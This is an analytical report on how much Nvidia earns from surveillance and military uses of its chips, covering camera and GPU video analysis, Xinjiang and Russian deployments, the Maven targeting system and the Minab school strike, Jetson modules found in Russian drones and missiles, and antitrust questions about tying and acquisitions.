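Suppose the police want to know whether a wanted man has passed through a railway station. A chip in each of the station's cameras turns the sensor's raw signal into a picture and compresses the video. In newer cameras, the chip also runs a small neural network that finds people, faces and number plates. The camera sends its video to a recorder in the station, often with a cropped picture of each face. The recorder stores the video and can analyse it if the cameras are too old to do so.

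A server then converts each face into a list of numbers, typically 512 of them, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It compares the new list with those of everyone in a police database. For ten million people, this takes about five billion multiplications per face. A camera chip doesn't have enough memory to hold the database, but a data-centre GPU can search it in a few milliseconds. One GPU can therefore serve many stations, so ordinary face recognition doesn't require many GPUs.

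| Layer | Main suppliers | Market in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera chip | SigmaStar (41%), Fullhan (25%), Novatek (15%) | 128 million AI chips, about $310 million |
| Recorder chip | SigmaStar (37%), Fullhan (27%), Novatek (11%) | 9 million AI chips, about $30 million |
| Server | Nvidia for GPUs, Intel for CPUs, increasingly Huawei in China | Rarely counted separately from other servers |

The percentages are shares of the number of AI chips sold. SigmaStar and Fullhan are Chinese, and Novatek is Taiwanese. The estimates probably undercount Ambarella, an American specialist in more expensive camera chips, which had total revenue of about $285 million in its financial year to January 2025. Even if the market were twice as large as estimated, it would equal only about 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue over the last four quarters.

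Camera brands can also mix suppliers. In *How To See If Your Camera Uses Huawei Hisilicon Chips*, the surveillance publication IPVM reports opening several cameras and finding an Axis-designed chip in an Axis model and an Ambarella chip in a Hikvision model. Axis also bought chips from Ambarella and Huawei for other models.

Nvidia earned about $512 million in 2024 from chips that process images inside machines, but most of that probably came from cars. It was not among the five largest suppliers of AI chips for security cameras and recorders, although the fifth-largest had sales of only $12.6 million.

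Nvidia's Jetson modules can analyse video on site, but they are expensive for this work. Nvidia's *RT-CV Performance* reports that, with a standard object detector, an H100 can handle 50 high-definition cameras at 30 frames a second and a Jetson Thor can handle four. A $3,000 Thor module therefore costs at least $750 per camera. A smaller module, the Jetson Orin NX with 8 gigabytes of memory, can process only 21 to 24 frames a second from a single camera, according to Nvidia. The operator can work around this limit by analysing every other frame. Camera chips avoid it by running much smaller detectors.

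### Metropolis

Nvidia's main surveillance software is Metropolis, a set of tools that other companies use to build video analysis systems. One of the tools, DeepStream, decodes video from many cameras and passes it to neural networks running on an Nvidia GPU. A company that builds its product on DeepStream has to replace that part of its software if it switches to another manufacturer's chips.

Metropolis now also includes a ready-made design for searching and summarising video. Like GR00T, it uses a vision-language model, which in this case answers questions about the video. Programmers previously had to write a separate rule for each event the system should detect, but a user can now ask, for example, whether anyone left a bag on a station platform. Scraba's *Give AI a Look* presents the design as a tool for companies and public bodies. In 2026 NVIDIA released a third version with an example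 for "smart cities", where local authorities use cameras and other sensors to manage traffic and public spaces.

Nvidia expects AI video analysis to create a great deal of demand, because people analyse less than 1% of the video that cameras record, according to its *AI Blueprint for Video Search and Summarization Now Available*. But most of the rest shows empty corridors and ordinary traffic, so how much is worth analysing depends on the cost.

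### Computing per camera

Nvidia's software cuts live video into ten-second clips and takes 80 frames from each. It converts these into 7,840 tokens, the small units of data that the model processes, and adds 56 tokens for the question. The model has about eight billion parameters, and each takes part in roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The computing for one clip is therefore about

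**2 × 8 billion × 7,896 ≈ 126 trillion operations**

Processing one camera's video continuously with this model takes about 12.6 trillion operations a second, and its weights alone need about eight gigabytes of memory. A cheap camera chip performs about one trillion operations a second and usually has less than a gigabyte of memory, so the model has to run on a larger computer.

Nvidia's *RTVI-VLM Performance* reports that one H100 can follow 51 live cameras if the model only answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a fire. The limit is 33 if the model also has to describe each clip. Nvidia recommends leaving 10% to 15% of this capacity free.

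The table leaves 15% free and uses the B300's cost of about $17,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. In the last row, the camera's own chip looks for possible incidents and sends an assumed ten clips an hour to the GPU for checking. The costs exclude electricity and the rest of the server.

| How the operator uses the model | Cameras per H100 | GPU cost per camera |
|---|---|---|
| Describes all video | 28 | $610 |
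| Answers one yes-or-no question about all video | 43 | $400 |
| Checks ten clips an hour | 1,550 | $11 |

Few operators would spend $400 on GPUs to analyse the video from a $100 camera. A prison or an airport might do so for its most important cameras, but elsewhere it makes more sense to have a cheap detector select clips for a language model to check. Nvidia also supports this approach. Its *Alert Verification Performance* reports a test in which one GPU ran a detector and another ran a language model, and the pair handled 40 cameras that each produced about five alerts a minute. Cameras in quiet corridors would produce far fewer alerts, so the language model's GPU could serve many more of them.

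Police can also wait until after a crime and search only the relevant recordings. A single data-centre GPU takes 265 seconds to summarise an hour of video, and eight GPUs take about 65, according to NVIDIA's *Video Summarization Performance*. If the single GPU rents for $2 to $3 an hour, summarising 100 hours of video would cost about $15 to $22. This could save a detective weeks of work but would add very little to Nvidia's hardware sales.

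An operator that already analyses all its video on servers may not need many more GPUs to switch from a standard object detector to a language model. An H100 can follow about as many cameras with a language model that answers yes or no, because the model examines only eight small frames a second while the detector examines 30 large ones. The additional demand for GPUs comes mainly from video that was previously analysed only on camera chips or not at all.

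Camera chips will also remain useful when language models are cheap. Nvidia's software shrinks each frame to 448 by 448 pixels, which is too coarse to read a distant number plate, so another system has to read it from the original picture. Camera chips are improving too, and in 2024 Ambarella announced one that can run small vision-language models inside a camera.

### Nvidia chips in state surveillance

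The best-known police use of Nvidia's chips is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has detained around a million people, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims. *China's surveillance state sucks up data*, a *New York Times* report from November 2020, found that Nvidia and Intel chips had powered the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center since it opened in 2016. Its computers searched surveillance video for faces and patterns of behaviour, tracked cars and monitored phones.

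The centre's supercomputer was the 221st fastest in the world in 2018 and the 135th fastest in November 2019, after the centre installed new chips. Two data centres run by the security forces stood next door, and six prisons and re-education centres were nearby, according to the part of the report that Low (2020) reproduces.

Nvidia and Intel told the newspaper that they had not known about the misuse of their technology. Two weeks later, the leaders of a US congressional commission wrote to Jensen Huang asking what Nvidia had known and how much it earned from blacklisted Chinese organisations. Their letter, published in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Xinjiang* (2020), says that the company Sugon built the centre and that the authorities used it for predictive policing, which tries to identify people as threats before they have done anything.

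The centre mattered much more to the people under surveillance than to Nvidia's revenue. In 2019, a supercomputer of that rank performed around two quadrillion calculations a second. A few hundred of Nvidia's best GPUs, costing a few million dollars, could have matched that speed. Nvidia's annual revenue at the time was about $11 billion.

In the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) reports that Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems used across the country, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. The partnerships lasted until the United States imposed sanctions. Kang also lists Nvidia among the American companies that knowingly sold technology to Chinese police or surveillance firms, and found from purchasing records that its chips were still critical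 to police systems in 2025.

Some of the evidence came from Nvidia's own social media posts. In 2022 the company wrote that the surveillance companies Watrix and GEOAI had used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that recognise people by how they walk. In an older post, it said that a Chinese police institute had used its chips for surveillance research.

Nvidia replied that it doesn't make surveillance systems or software, doesn't work with the police in China, and no longer has relationships with Watrix or GEOAI. AP (2025) notes that Nvidia did not address its past work with the police. The statement about software is accurate only if "surveillance software" means a finished product, because Nvidia's Metropolis contains the main parts of one.

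Newer documents show how widely such systems use ordinary American hardware. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates security threats, examined Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025. In one contract, a vocational school run by a sanctioned paramilitary organisation specified American processors and graphics cards for a system that tracks students' movements, meals and compliance with curfews. US limits on AI chip exports did not cover these chips because they were too weak. C4ADS does not identify the graphics cards as Nvidia's.

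Russia has also used Nvidia's chips. Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023) describes how the authorities use face recognition to detain protesters and other critics. Two companies that supplied Moscow's system, VisionLabs and NtechLab, use Nvidia chips to compare faces with a database, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. Nvidia stopped selling to Russian companies in March 2022 and says it has complied with all export controls. Reuters found customs records of imports of its chips until October 2022, so they may have reached Russia through other sellers.

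### What US restrictions changed

In October 2019 the United States put Hikvision, Dahua and other Chinese surveillance companies on its Entity List, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. By December 2020 it had listed 48 Chinese companies and government bodies over abuses in Xinjiang. These restrictions ended Nvidia's partnerships with the largest camera makers.

Separate restrictions on Huawei affected camera chips more. Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, once supplied 70% of the chips in network cameras and 90% of those in recorders, according to ijiwei, a Chinese semiconductor news site. In 2020 the United States stopped factories that used American technology, including TSMC's, from making Huawei's chips without a licence. HiSilicon lost most of its supply, and camera makers could not get enough powerful AI chips.

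Western camera makers had another reason to avoid HiSilicon, because a 2018 US law barred federal agencies from buying equipment that relied on Huawei components. Qualcomm saw an opportunity and offered them its own chips, as *A closer look at Qualcomm’s move into the IP camera SoC market* describes.

In China, smaller local companies filled most of the gap left by HiSilicon. SigmaStar, founded in 2017, and Fullhan together supplied two-thirds of the world's AI chips for security cameras and recorders in 2024. Demand for AI cameras would have helped them anyway, but the restrictions removed their strongest competitor. They could also replace HiSilicon fairly quickly because a camera chip doesn't require the most advanced factories. HiSilicon began shipping surveillance chips again in 2023.

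The restrictions produced domestic substitutes for the chips in cameras within a few years, but only partial substitutes for those in servers. Brookings (2020) found that China had no viable domestic alternatives to the chips and storage it bought from Western companies. Huawei has since become a serious competitor to Nvidia in China, but Xinjiang's data centres still require compatibility with American technology, according to C4ADS.

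### What surveillance is worth to Nvidia

The per-camera estimates give a rough limit on future demand. If the buyers of all 128 million AI cameras sold in 2024 had wanted a language model to watch their footage continuously and answer one yes-or-no question, they would have needed about $51 billion worth of GPUs. If the model had checked only ten clips an hour from each camera, they would have needed $1.4 billion worth. If it had watched one camera in twenty continuously and checked the rest occasionally, the total would have been about $3.9 billion, or 1% of Nvidia's revenue over the last four quarters.

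Nvidia would not win all of the demand from surveillance. China has more surveillance cameras than the rest of the world combined, according to analysts cited by Kang, and it is also where Nvidia is losing the most ground to local suppliers.

Surveillance customers mostly use the same GPUs as other data-centre customers. This saves Nvidia the cost of designing a special chip, but surveillance itself does little to strengthen Nvidia's position. The extra lock-in comes from Nvidia's Metropolis software, and language models may weaken that lock-in. Nvidia's standard video detection depends on DeepStream and other software that runs only on Nvidia chips. Its newer video design runs the language model with vLLM, an open-source program that also works on AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs. As these models take over more of the analysis, operators may need more data-centre chips but find it easier to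 buy them from other suppliers.

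## Defence

Armed forces analyse video with much the same technology as police, and also put AI chips in weapons. Intelligence and planning systems run on data-centre chips, while drones and missiles carry small modules such as Jetson.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's best-known AI system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract in 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five of the commands that run US military operations. In March 2026 the Pentagon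 made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

Maven combines several kinds of AI. Image detectors mark objects such as vehicles and buildings, and other software compares them with intelligence records. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model, Claude, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. Officers then review the proposed targets and decide what to strike.

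Outsiders don't know which chips Maven runs on. Nvidia's GPUs probably handle much of its computing, because most developers of image detectors use them. But Palantir and Anthropic began offering Claude to US defence agencies through Amazon's cloud in 2024, and Amazon runs Claude on its own Trainium chips as well as on GPUs. An army that uses Maven more may therefore also increase demand for chips from Nvidia's competitors.

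Spending on Maven is also small compared with Nvidia's revenue. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Most of that money pays for software, but even if Palantir spent all of it on Nvidia's chips over five years, Nvidia would receive $260 million a year, or 0.07% of its revenue over the last four quarters.

The computing is fairly cheap. At the earlier estimate of $610 in GPUs per camera, a language model could describe live video from 10,000 drones using about $6 million in chips. Processing satellite images and radar data would add to this, and secret networks need spare chips because they can't use the public cloud for extra capacity. Even at ten times the cost, the chips would come to $61 million.

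### The war on Iran and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll there at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts it at more than 170 people.

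The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guards, and US databases still listed the site as military. Satellite images show that the school was separate from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The outdated record went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation that this account comes from.

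Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven was one of the causes. Some users had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human error had caused the strike (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Three sources later told CNN that commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform.

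These accounts are mostly consistent. The database was wrong, Maven passed the error on, and almost nobody was left to catch it. Torpey reports that the command responsible for the war had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch. The accounts differ mainly on what Maven's users saw. If the warnings appeared in Maven itself, the people who dismissed them bear most of the blame, but if Maven presented a years-old record as a sound target without any warning, its design made the mistake easier to make. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing its review, but had not done so by late November. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target.

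A faster chip would not have corrected the record. Palantir has since added a feature that checks the intelligence behind each target again for inconsistencies, which takes extra computing. But if a language model read a million tokens about each of the 13,500 targets that US forces struck in Iran, at an assumed $10 per million tokens, the check would cost $135,000. Better checking would save lives, but the spending would be too small to noticeably change Nvidia's sales.

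### Nvidia's partnership with Palantir

Nvidia and Palantir announced in October 2025 that Palantir would build Nvidia's software libraries and Nemotron language models into its platform. *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they launched a joint product for managing supply chains. It combines Nemotron with Palantir's Foundry, which brings an organisation's data together, and Ontology, which links the data to real things such as parts and suppliers. The companies call it "sovereign" AI, a term for systems that a government or company can run under its own control. Nvidia is the first customer and uses it to manage production of server racks with 1.3 million parts each.

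The product is for managing supply chains, not choosing targets, but armies also have supply chains, and many already use Palantir. Poland has just signed a $300 million contract to bring Palantir's software into every branch of its military (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*). If Palantir tunes its software for Nvidia's chips first, customers like Poland will have a reason to buy those chips without comparing them with AMD's.

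Palantir's interests differ from Nvidia's. It wants to sell its software to customers regardless of what hardware they own, and anyone can download Nemotron and adapt it to other chips. The partnership gives Nvidia a good sales channel in defence, but Palantir could help a competitor sell in the same way.

### What examiners found in Russian weapons

A drone that depends on a pilot or on satellite navigation can fail when the enemy jams its radio signals. An onboard computer can recognise landmarks and targets from camera images alone. Much of the public evidence about which chips these computers use comes from Ukraine, where specialists take apart downed Russian weapons and the military intelligence agency publishes lists of the parts they identify.

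In June 2025 Ukraine's defence intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and choose its own targets. Its computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the generation before Jetson Thor, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025). Most of its other parts were also Chinese. The drone had a single satellite navigation module, and the agency thinks it navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the area. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) names a different Leetop board but the same Nvidia module, and adds that Russia has reportedly flown the drones in groups of two to about six.

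Examiners have since found Jetson Orin modules in several other weapons:

| Weapon | Computer | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin on a Chinese board | June 2025 |
| Shahed-type long-range drone | Jetson Orin | June 2025 |
| S-71 Monokhrom cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | August 2026 |
| Drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia | Jetson Orin | August 2026 |
| Other Geran drones, the Russian version of the Shahed | Raspberry Pi 4 | In use since 2023 |

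The first Shahed in the table fell in Ukraine on or before 19 June 2025, and its module processed camera images, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*. The intelligence agency was more cautious about the missile, saying that the module "may indicate" the use of AI, in a statement quoted in ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). A Jetson can also do simpler work, such as processing video, so finding one doesn't prove that a weapon picks its own targets.

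The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much stronger. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software on the module and could read which objects it was set to detect. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, describes the drone, which killed three civilians, as guided entirely by an experimental AI system.

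In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Nvidia said that its Jetson Orin modules are consumer-grade products "not designed for military purposes", and that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that Nvidia pointed to the trade in used modules after the discovery. The module in the missile was fairly new, however. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* cites Ukrainian data that date it to March 2025, three years after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia.

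The quantities seem small. US investigators estimated that smugglers brought about $17 million of Nvidia hardware of all kinds into Russia in 2023, according to TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer*. Even if all of it had been $249 modules, that would have been only about 68,000 modules.

Russia's willingness to smuggle Jetsons suggests how useful they are. Levytska (2026) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* that the Ukrainian agency believes Russia still can't fully replace foreign components with its own. But Russian engineers also use the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap British hobby computer with no dedicated AI accelerator, according to UNITED24 Media's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia's Geran Strike Drone Despite Sanctions*. They seem to choose whatever they can get that is good enough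 for the job.

### Western drones

Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* lists the Western drone makers Helsing, from Germany, and Skydio, from the United States, among the defence companies that use Jetson. It attributes the module's popularity to its small size and low price for its computing power. Jetson's compatibility with Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also helps developers when they have to retrain a target detector because the enemy has changed its camouflage or vehicles.

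Qualcomm is the main alternative to Nvidia. Skydio's X10 contains both a Jetson Orin and a Qualcomm processor. ModalAI, an American company, builds its VOXL 2 drone computer around a Qualcomm chip and assembles it in the United States. The board weighs 16 grams and also works as the autopilot, so a small drone doesn't need a separate one. Another competitor, Auterion, won a Pentagon contract in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits for about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. That price includes software, so the chip accounts for only part of it.

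### How much military modules could bring in

Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Adding half a million for the United States and its allies gives a market of five million a year, excluding Russia and China. Most of these drones have a human pilot and no AI computer.

The next table assumes that a tenth of them carry a Jetson. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the price as $249, the price of Nvidia's cheapest Orin developer kit. For long-range drones and missiles, the table uses the Orin NX, the model found in the Russian missile, at its launch price of $599. For larger machines, it uses a Thor. The numbers of these weapons and Nvidia's share of them are deliberately generous guesses.

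| Type of weapon | Built per year | Share with a Jetson | Module price | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | 5,000,000 | 10% | $249 | $125 million |
| Long-range drones and missiles | 100,000 | 50% | $599 | $30 million |
| Military vehicles, boats and aircraft | 20,000 | 50% | $2,999 | $30 million |
| Total | | | | About $185 million |

This equals 0.05% of Nvidia's revenue over the last four quarters, and less than 2% of its revenue from physical AI. If all five million small drones carried a Jetson, the total would rise to $1.3 billion, about Nvidia's current daily revenue.

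Military data centres could bring in more, but budgets limit them as well. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, most of it for the drones, boats and vehicles themselves. A tenth of the full request would equal 0.4% of Nvidia's revenue. Secret programmes and ordinary cloud contracts would add to the figure, but they would have to be enormous to make defence a significant share of Nvidia's revenue.

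### What keeps a military customer

Before a US military network can run a new system, an official has to formally authorise it and accept its security risks, and a major change can require another review. Engineers who work on secret systems also need security clearances, which can take many months to obtain. These rules make it hard to replace Palantir, which also employs several former senior officers. They protect Nvidia less, because Palantir could move Maven's models to other chips in a cloud that the military has already approved, and the officers using Maven might not notice the change.

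Changing the chip inside a weapon means repeating tests for heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference. As with robots, this protects Nvidia less when more units are still to be built. If a rival's module saved $300 on each of 5,000 missiles, the total saving of $1.5 million would be less than the price of one Tomahawk, and a single extra test firing could cost more than that. An army that builds 500,000 drones a year and saves $100 on each would save $50 million annually, which would pay for much new software and testing.

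Most attack drones also fly only once, so armies have no old fleet to maintain. In Ukraine, manufacturers on both sides change their designs every few months to cope with new jamming, and each time they could choose a chip from one of Nvidia's competitors.

Military aircraft and ships can serve for forty years, but Nvidia usually sells a Jetson module for five to ten, so the military has to stockpile spares or redesign the computer several times. It may well stay with Nvidia to keep using its CUDA code, but it can invite competing bids for each redesign.

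### Rules against depending on one supplier

The Pentagon has long worried about relying on a single company. US law generally requires competition for defence contracts, and it allows an agency to exclude a supplier from a particular purchase to keep an alternative supplier in business. Major weapons programmes must also use modular designs with open interfaces where practical, so that another company's computer can fit into the same slot. These interfaces cover connectors and data formats, but someone would still have to port the CUDA code to the new computer.

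The US nuclear weapons laboratories already split their orders between AMD and Nvidia. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons, uses AMD chips, while Los Alamos chose Nvidia chips for its next weapons-simulation machine. The government therefore has experts who can run demanding classified software on either company's hardware.

The Pentagon accredits trusted American factories to make sensitive custom chips, but ordinary commercial modules don't need to come from them. The requirement therefore doesn't exclude Nvidia's Jetson Orin, whose processor Samsung makes in South Korea. A separate law bars the US military from buying drones with certain Chinese components, including cameras and flight controllers. This shuts out Chinese competitors, but it helps Qualcomm as much as Nvidia.

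Price may be Nvidia's biggest obstacle in small drones. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which plans to buy more than 300,000 drones, aims to cut the price from $5,000 to $2,300 each. A $249 module would account for 11% of the lower price, and a $599 one 26%. A drone that only has to follow a target its pilot has selected can use a much weaker chip, so manufacturers under pressure to cut costs will probably look for savings in the computer first.

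### A strategic asset of the state

The US government might also protect Nvidia if its armed forces depended on the company. There is some evidence that governments think like this. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration defended one of Elon Musk's data centres in a federal lawsuit by pointing out that the military had used the centre's AI in strikes on Iran. The government could make a similar argument for protecting Nvidia, since Musk's AI company relies heavily on its GPUs.

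Anthropic's usefulness to the military, by contrast, did not protect it from the government. Claude was in use with Maven during the war, yet the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the military's use of its models. A judge permanently blocked the label in August, finding it illegal and without basis (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*).

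The Pentagon would find it harder to exclude Nvidia than a language-model supplier, because it can replace one model with another much more easily than it can replace the GPUs in every cloud it uses. But this dependence comes from Nvidia's civilian data-centre business, and would be just as great if Nvidia stopped selling modules for drones.

Governments may also care more about factories than about chip designers. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, which had fallen far behind Nvidia in AI but could make advanced chips on American soil. Strategic importance can bring restrictions too, and Nvidia has already lost much of its business in China because of US export controls. A clearer sign of protection would be officials sparing Nvidia a penalty or a rule and giving the military's dependence on its chips as the reason.

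## What competition authorities are examining

The United States, France and China are investigating Nvidia, but none has reached a final decision that it broke competition law. Dominance alone is not illegal, so a company may win almost every customer by making the best chip. US law then lets it charge whatever those customers will pay. European law allows cases over excessive prices, but authorities rarely bring them.

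A dominant company breaks the law when it protects or extends its position by shutting out competitors instead of offering something better. Nvidia can legally sell a GPU that is much faster than AMD's, but it would probably be acting illegally if it threatened to delay customers' next delivery for also buying from AMD. The European Commission's 2024 finding that Nvidia was likely dominant therefore did not mean that Nvidia had broken the law.

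Merger rules are stricter in that an authority can block a purchase that would probably reduce competition, even if neither company has abused its position.

### How tying works, and when it pays

A dominant company can extend its power into a second market by tying, which means supplying one product, or offering good terms on it, only to customers who also buy another. It can get a similar result by designing its product to work badly with rivals' equipment, or by buying a company its rivals depend on.

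Economists at the University of Chicago argued from the 1950s that tying usually gains a monopolist nothing. Suppose a customer will pay up to $50,000 for a GPU and the network card that connects it to other GPUs. Several companies sell the card for $2,000, which is also what it would cost Nvidia to make. Nvidia can charge $48,000 for the GPU alone. If the GPU costs $10,000 to make, Nvidia earns a profit of $38,000. If Nvidia sells only the pair, it receives $50,000, spends $12,000 and again earns $38,000. It could raise the price of its card to $3,000, but would then have to cut the price of the GPU to $47,000.

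Tying can even reduce Nvidia's profit. If a rival's card is worth $200 more to the customer than Nvidia's, Nvidia could charge $48,200 for the GPU alone. By insisting on its own card, it gives up that $200. On this view, a monopolist that ties probably has an innocent reason, such as making sure the parts work together.

Michael Whinston showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) that the argument can fail if the rival needs large sales to survive and some customers want only the second product. Suppose the rival sells 60,000 cards a year to Nvidia's GPU customers and 40,000 to others. It earns $300 on each, or $30 million in total, and spends $20 million on development. If Nvidia ties the two products, the rival keeps only the 40,000 other sales, earns $12 million and has to close. Nvidia can then charge those other customers $2,500 for a card.

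*The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002), by Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman, describes a different motive: the monopolist ties to protect its original product. A newcomer might plan to sell network cards first and its own GPU later. Entering both markets costs $110 million, and it expects to earn $30 million from cards and $90 million from GPUs. If tying cuts its earnings from cards to $12 million, its total falls to $102 million and it stays out of both markets. If its GPU would have forced Nvidia to cut prices by $5,000, buyers don't get that price cut.

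| Effect of tying on Nvidia's yearly profit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU customers get a card they like less | 60,000 × $200 | –$12 million |
| Other customers pay more for cards (Whinston) | 40,000 × $500 | +$20 million |
| No new GPU competitor appears (Carlton and Waldman) | 60,000 × $5,000 | +$300 million |

With these invented numbers, protecting the GPU business is worth far more than taking over the market for cards. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that newcomers are most dangerous to established platforms when they come through a neighbouring market, as this one does.

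### Whether tying would pay in chips

The Chicago argument assumes that the monopolist already charges as much as customers will pay. Nvidia apparently doesn't, because customers are still waiting for GPUs. A customer that would pay $5,000 extra for early delivery will still buy even if it also has to take a less attractive network card. Tying therefore costs Nvidia little while GPUs are scarce.

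Nvidia could raise its GPU prices instead, but this would give customers another reason to design their own chips, and the extra income would end when the shortage did. Networking equipment brings in income for longer because a customer's next machines have to connect to it.

Networking brought Nvidia $8.2 billion in the October 2025 quarter, more than physical AI seems to have brought in during that whole fiscal year. Tying would not drive out Broadcom, which sells network chips to many other customers and already competes in AI accelerators. Small networking companies are much more vulnerable, as are start-ups that hope to move from one part of the data centre into another.

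Nvidia would gain relatively little by tying robot modules to its GPUs. A company buying 10,000 B300 GPUs for $430 million might also need 10,000 robot modules. If Nvidia required it to buy $3,000 Jetson modules with the GPUs, when a rival's modules cost $600 less, the company would pay an extra $6 million, or 1.4% of its GPU bill. It would probably accept. But Nvidia would make only about $17 million in gross profit on the modules if Jetson's margin is like that of its gaming products, compared with more than $300 million on the GPUs. Nvidia also could not expect to have the robot-module market to itself, because Qualcomm would survive on its phone business.

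Many robot start-ups also rent their GPUs from cloud companies, so Nvidia makes no direct GPU sale to them that it could attach a condition to. Large companies that buy both GPUs and robot products from Nvidia are more likely targets for tying. Amazon's agreement in August covered both GPUs and Jetson, but that would be tying only if Amazon could not have bought the GPUs on the same terms without the robot products, and nobody has reported that.

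### The US investigations

| Authority | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's sales methods, investments and acquisitions | Investigation open, no charges |
| US Justice Department | Groq licence, December 2025 | Formal demand for information, reported September 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Hugging Face purchase, announced September 2026 | Questions to the industry, reported October 2026 |
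| French competition authority | CUDA and investments in cloud companies | Investigation "nearing the end", July 2026 |
| China's market regulator | Conditions on the Mellanox purchase | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, September 2025 |
| European Commission | Run:ai purchase | Cleared, December 2024 |

The Justice Department's main investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, explains that officials are also asking about tying, specifically whether Nvidia offered larger GPU allocations to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

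Nvidia's records could largely show whether it supplies GPUs sooner to customers that also buy its networking equipment. If customers that bought networking elsewhere waited longer than similar customers that bought everything from Nvidia, the company would have to explain why. US courts are strict about tying when a seller with market power forces customers to take a separate product, though they have been more cautious about condemning it in cases involving software platforms.

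The investigation has survived a change of president, which suggests that Nvidia's importance to the government has not made it immune from scrutiny. But when reporters asked about Hugging Face, the department added that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. This is an odd thing for a competition enforcer to volunteer, and it leaves some doubt about how hard the department will pursue the case.

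Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that more than 18 million developers use the platform, which holds more than three million AI models. Officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals.

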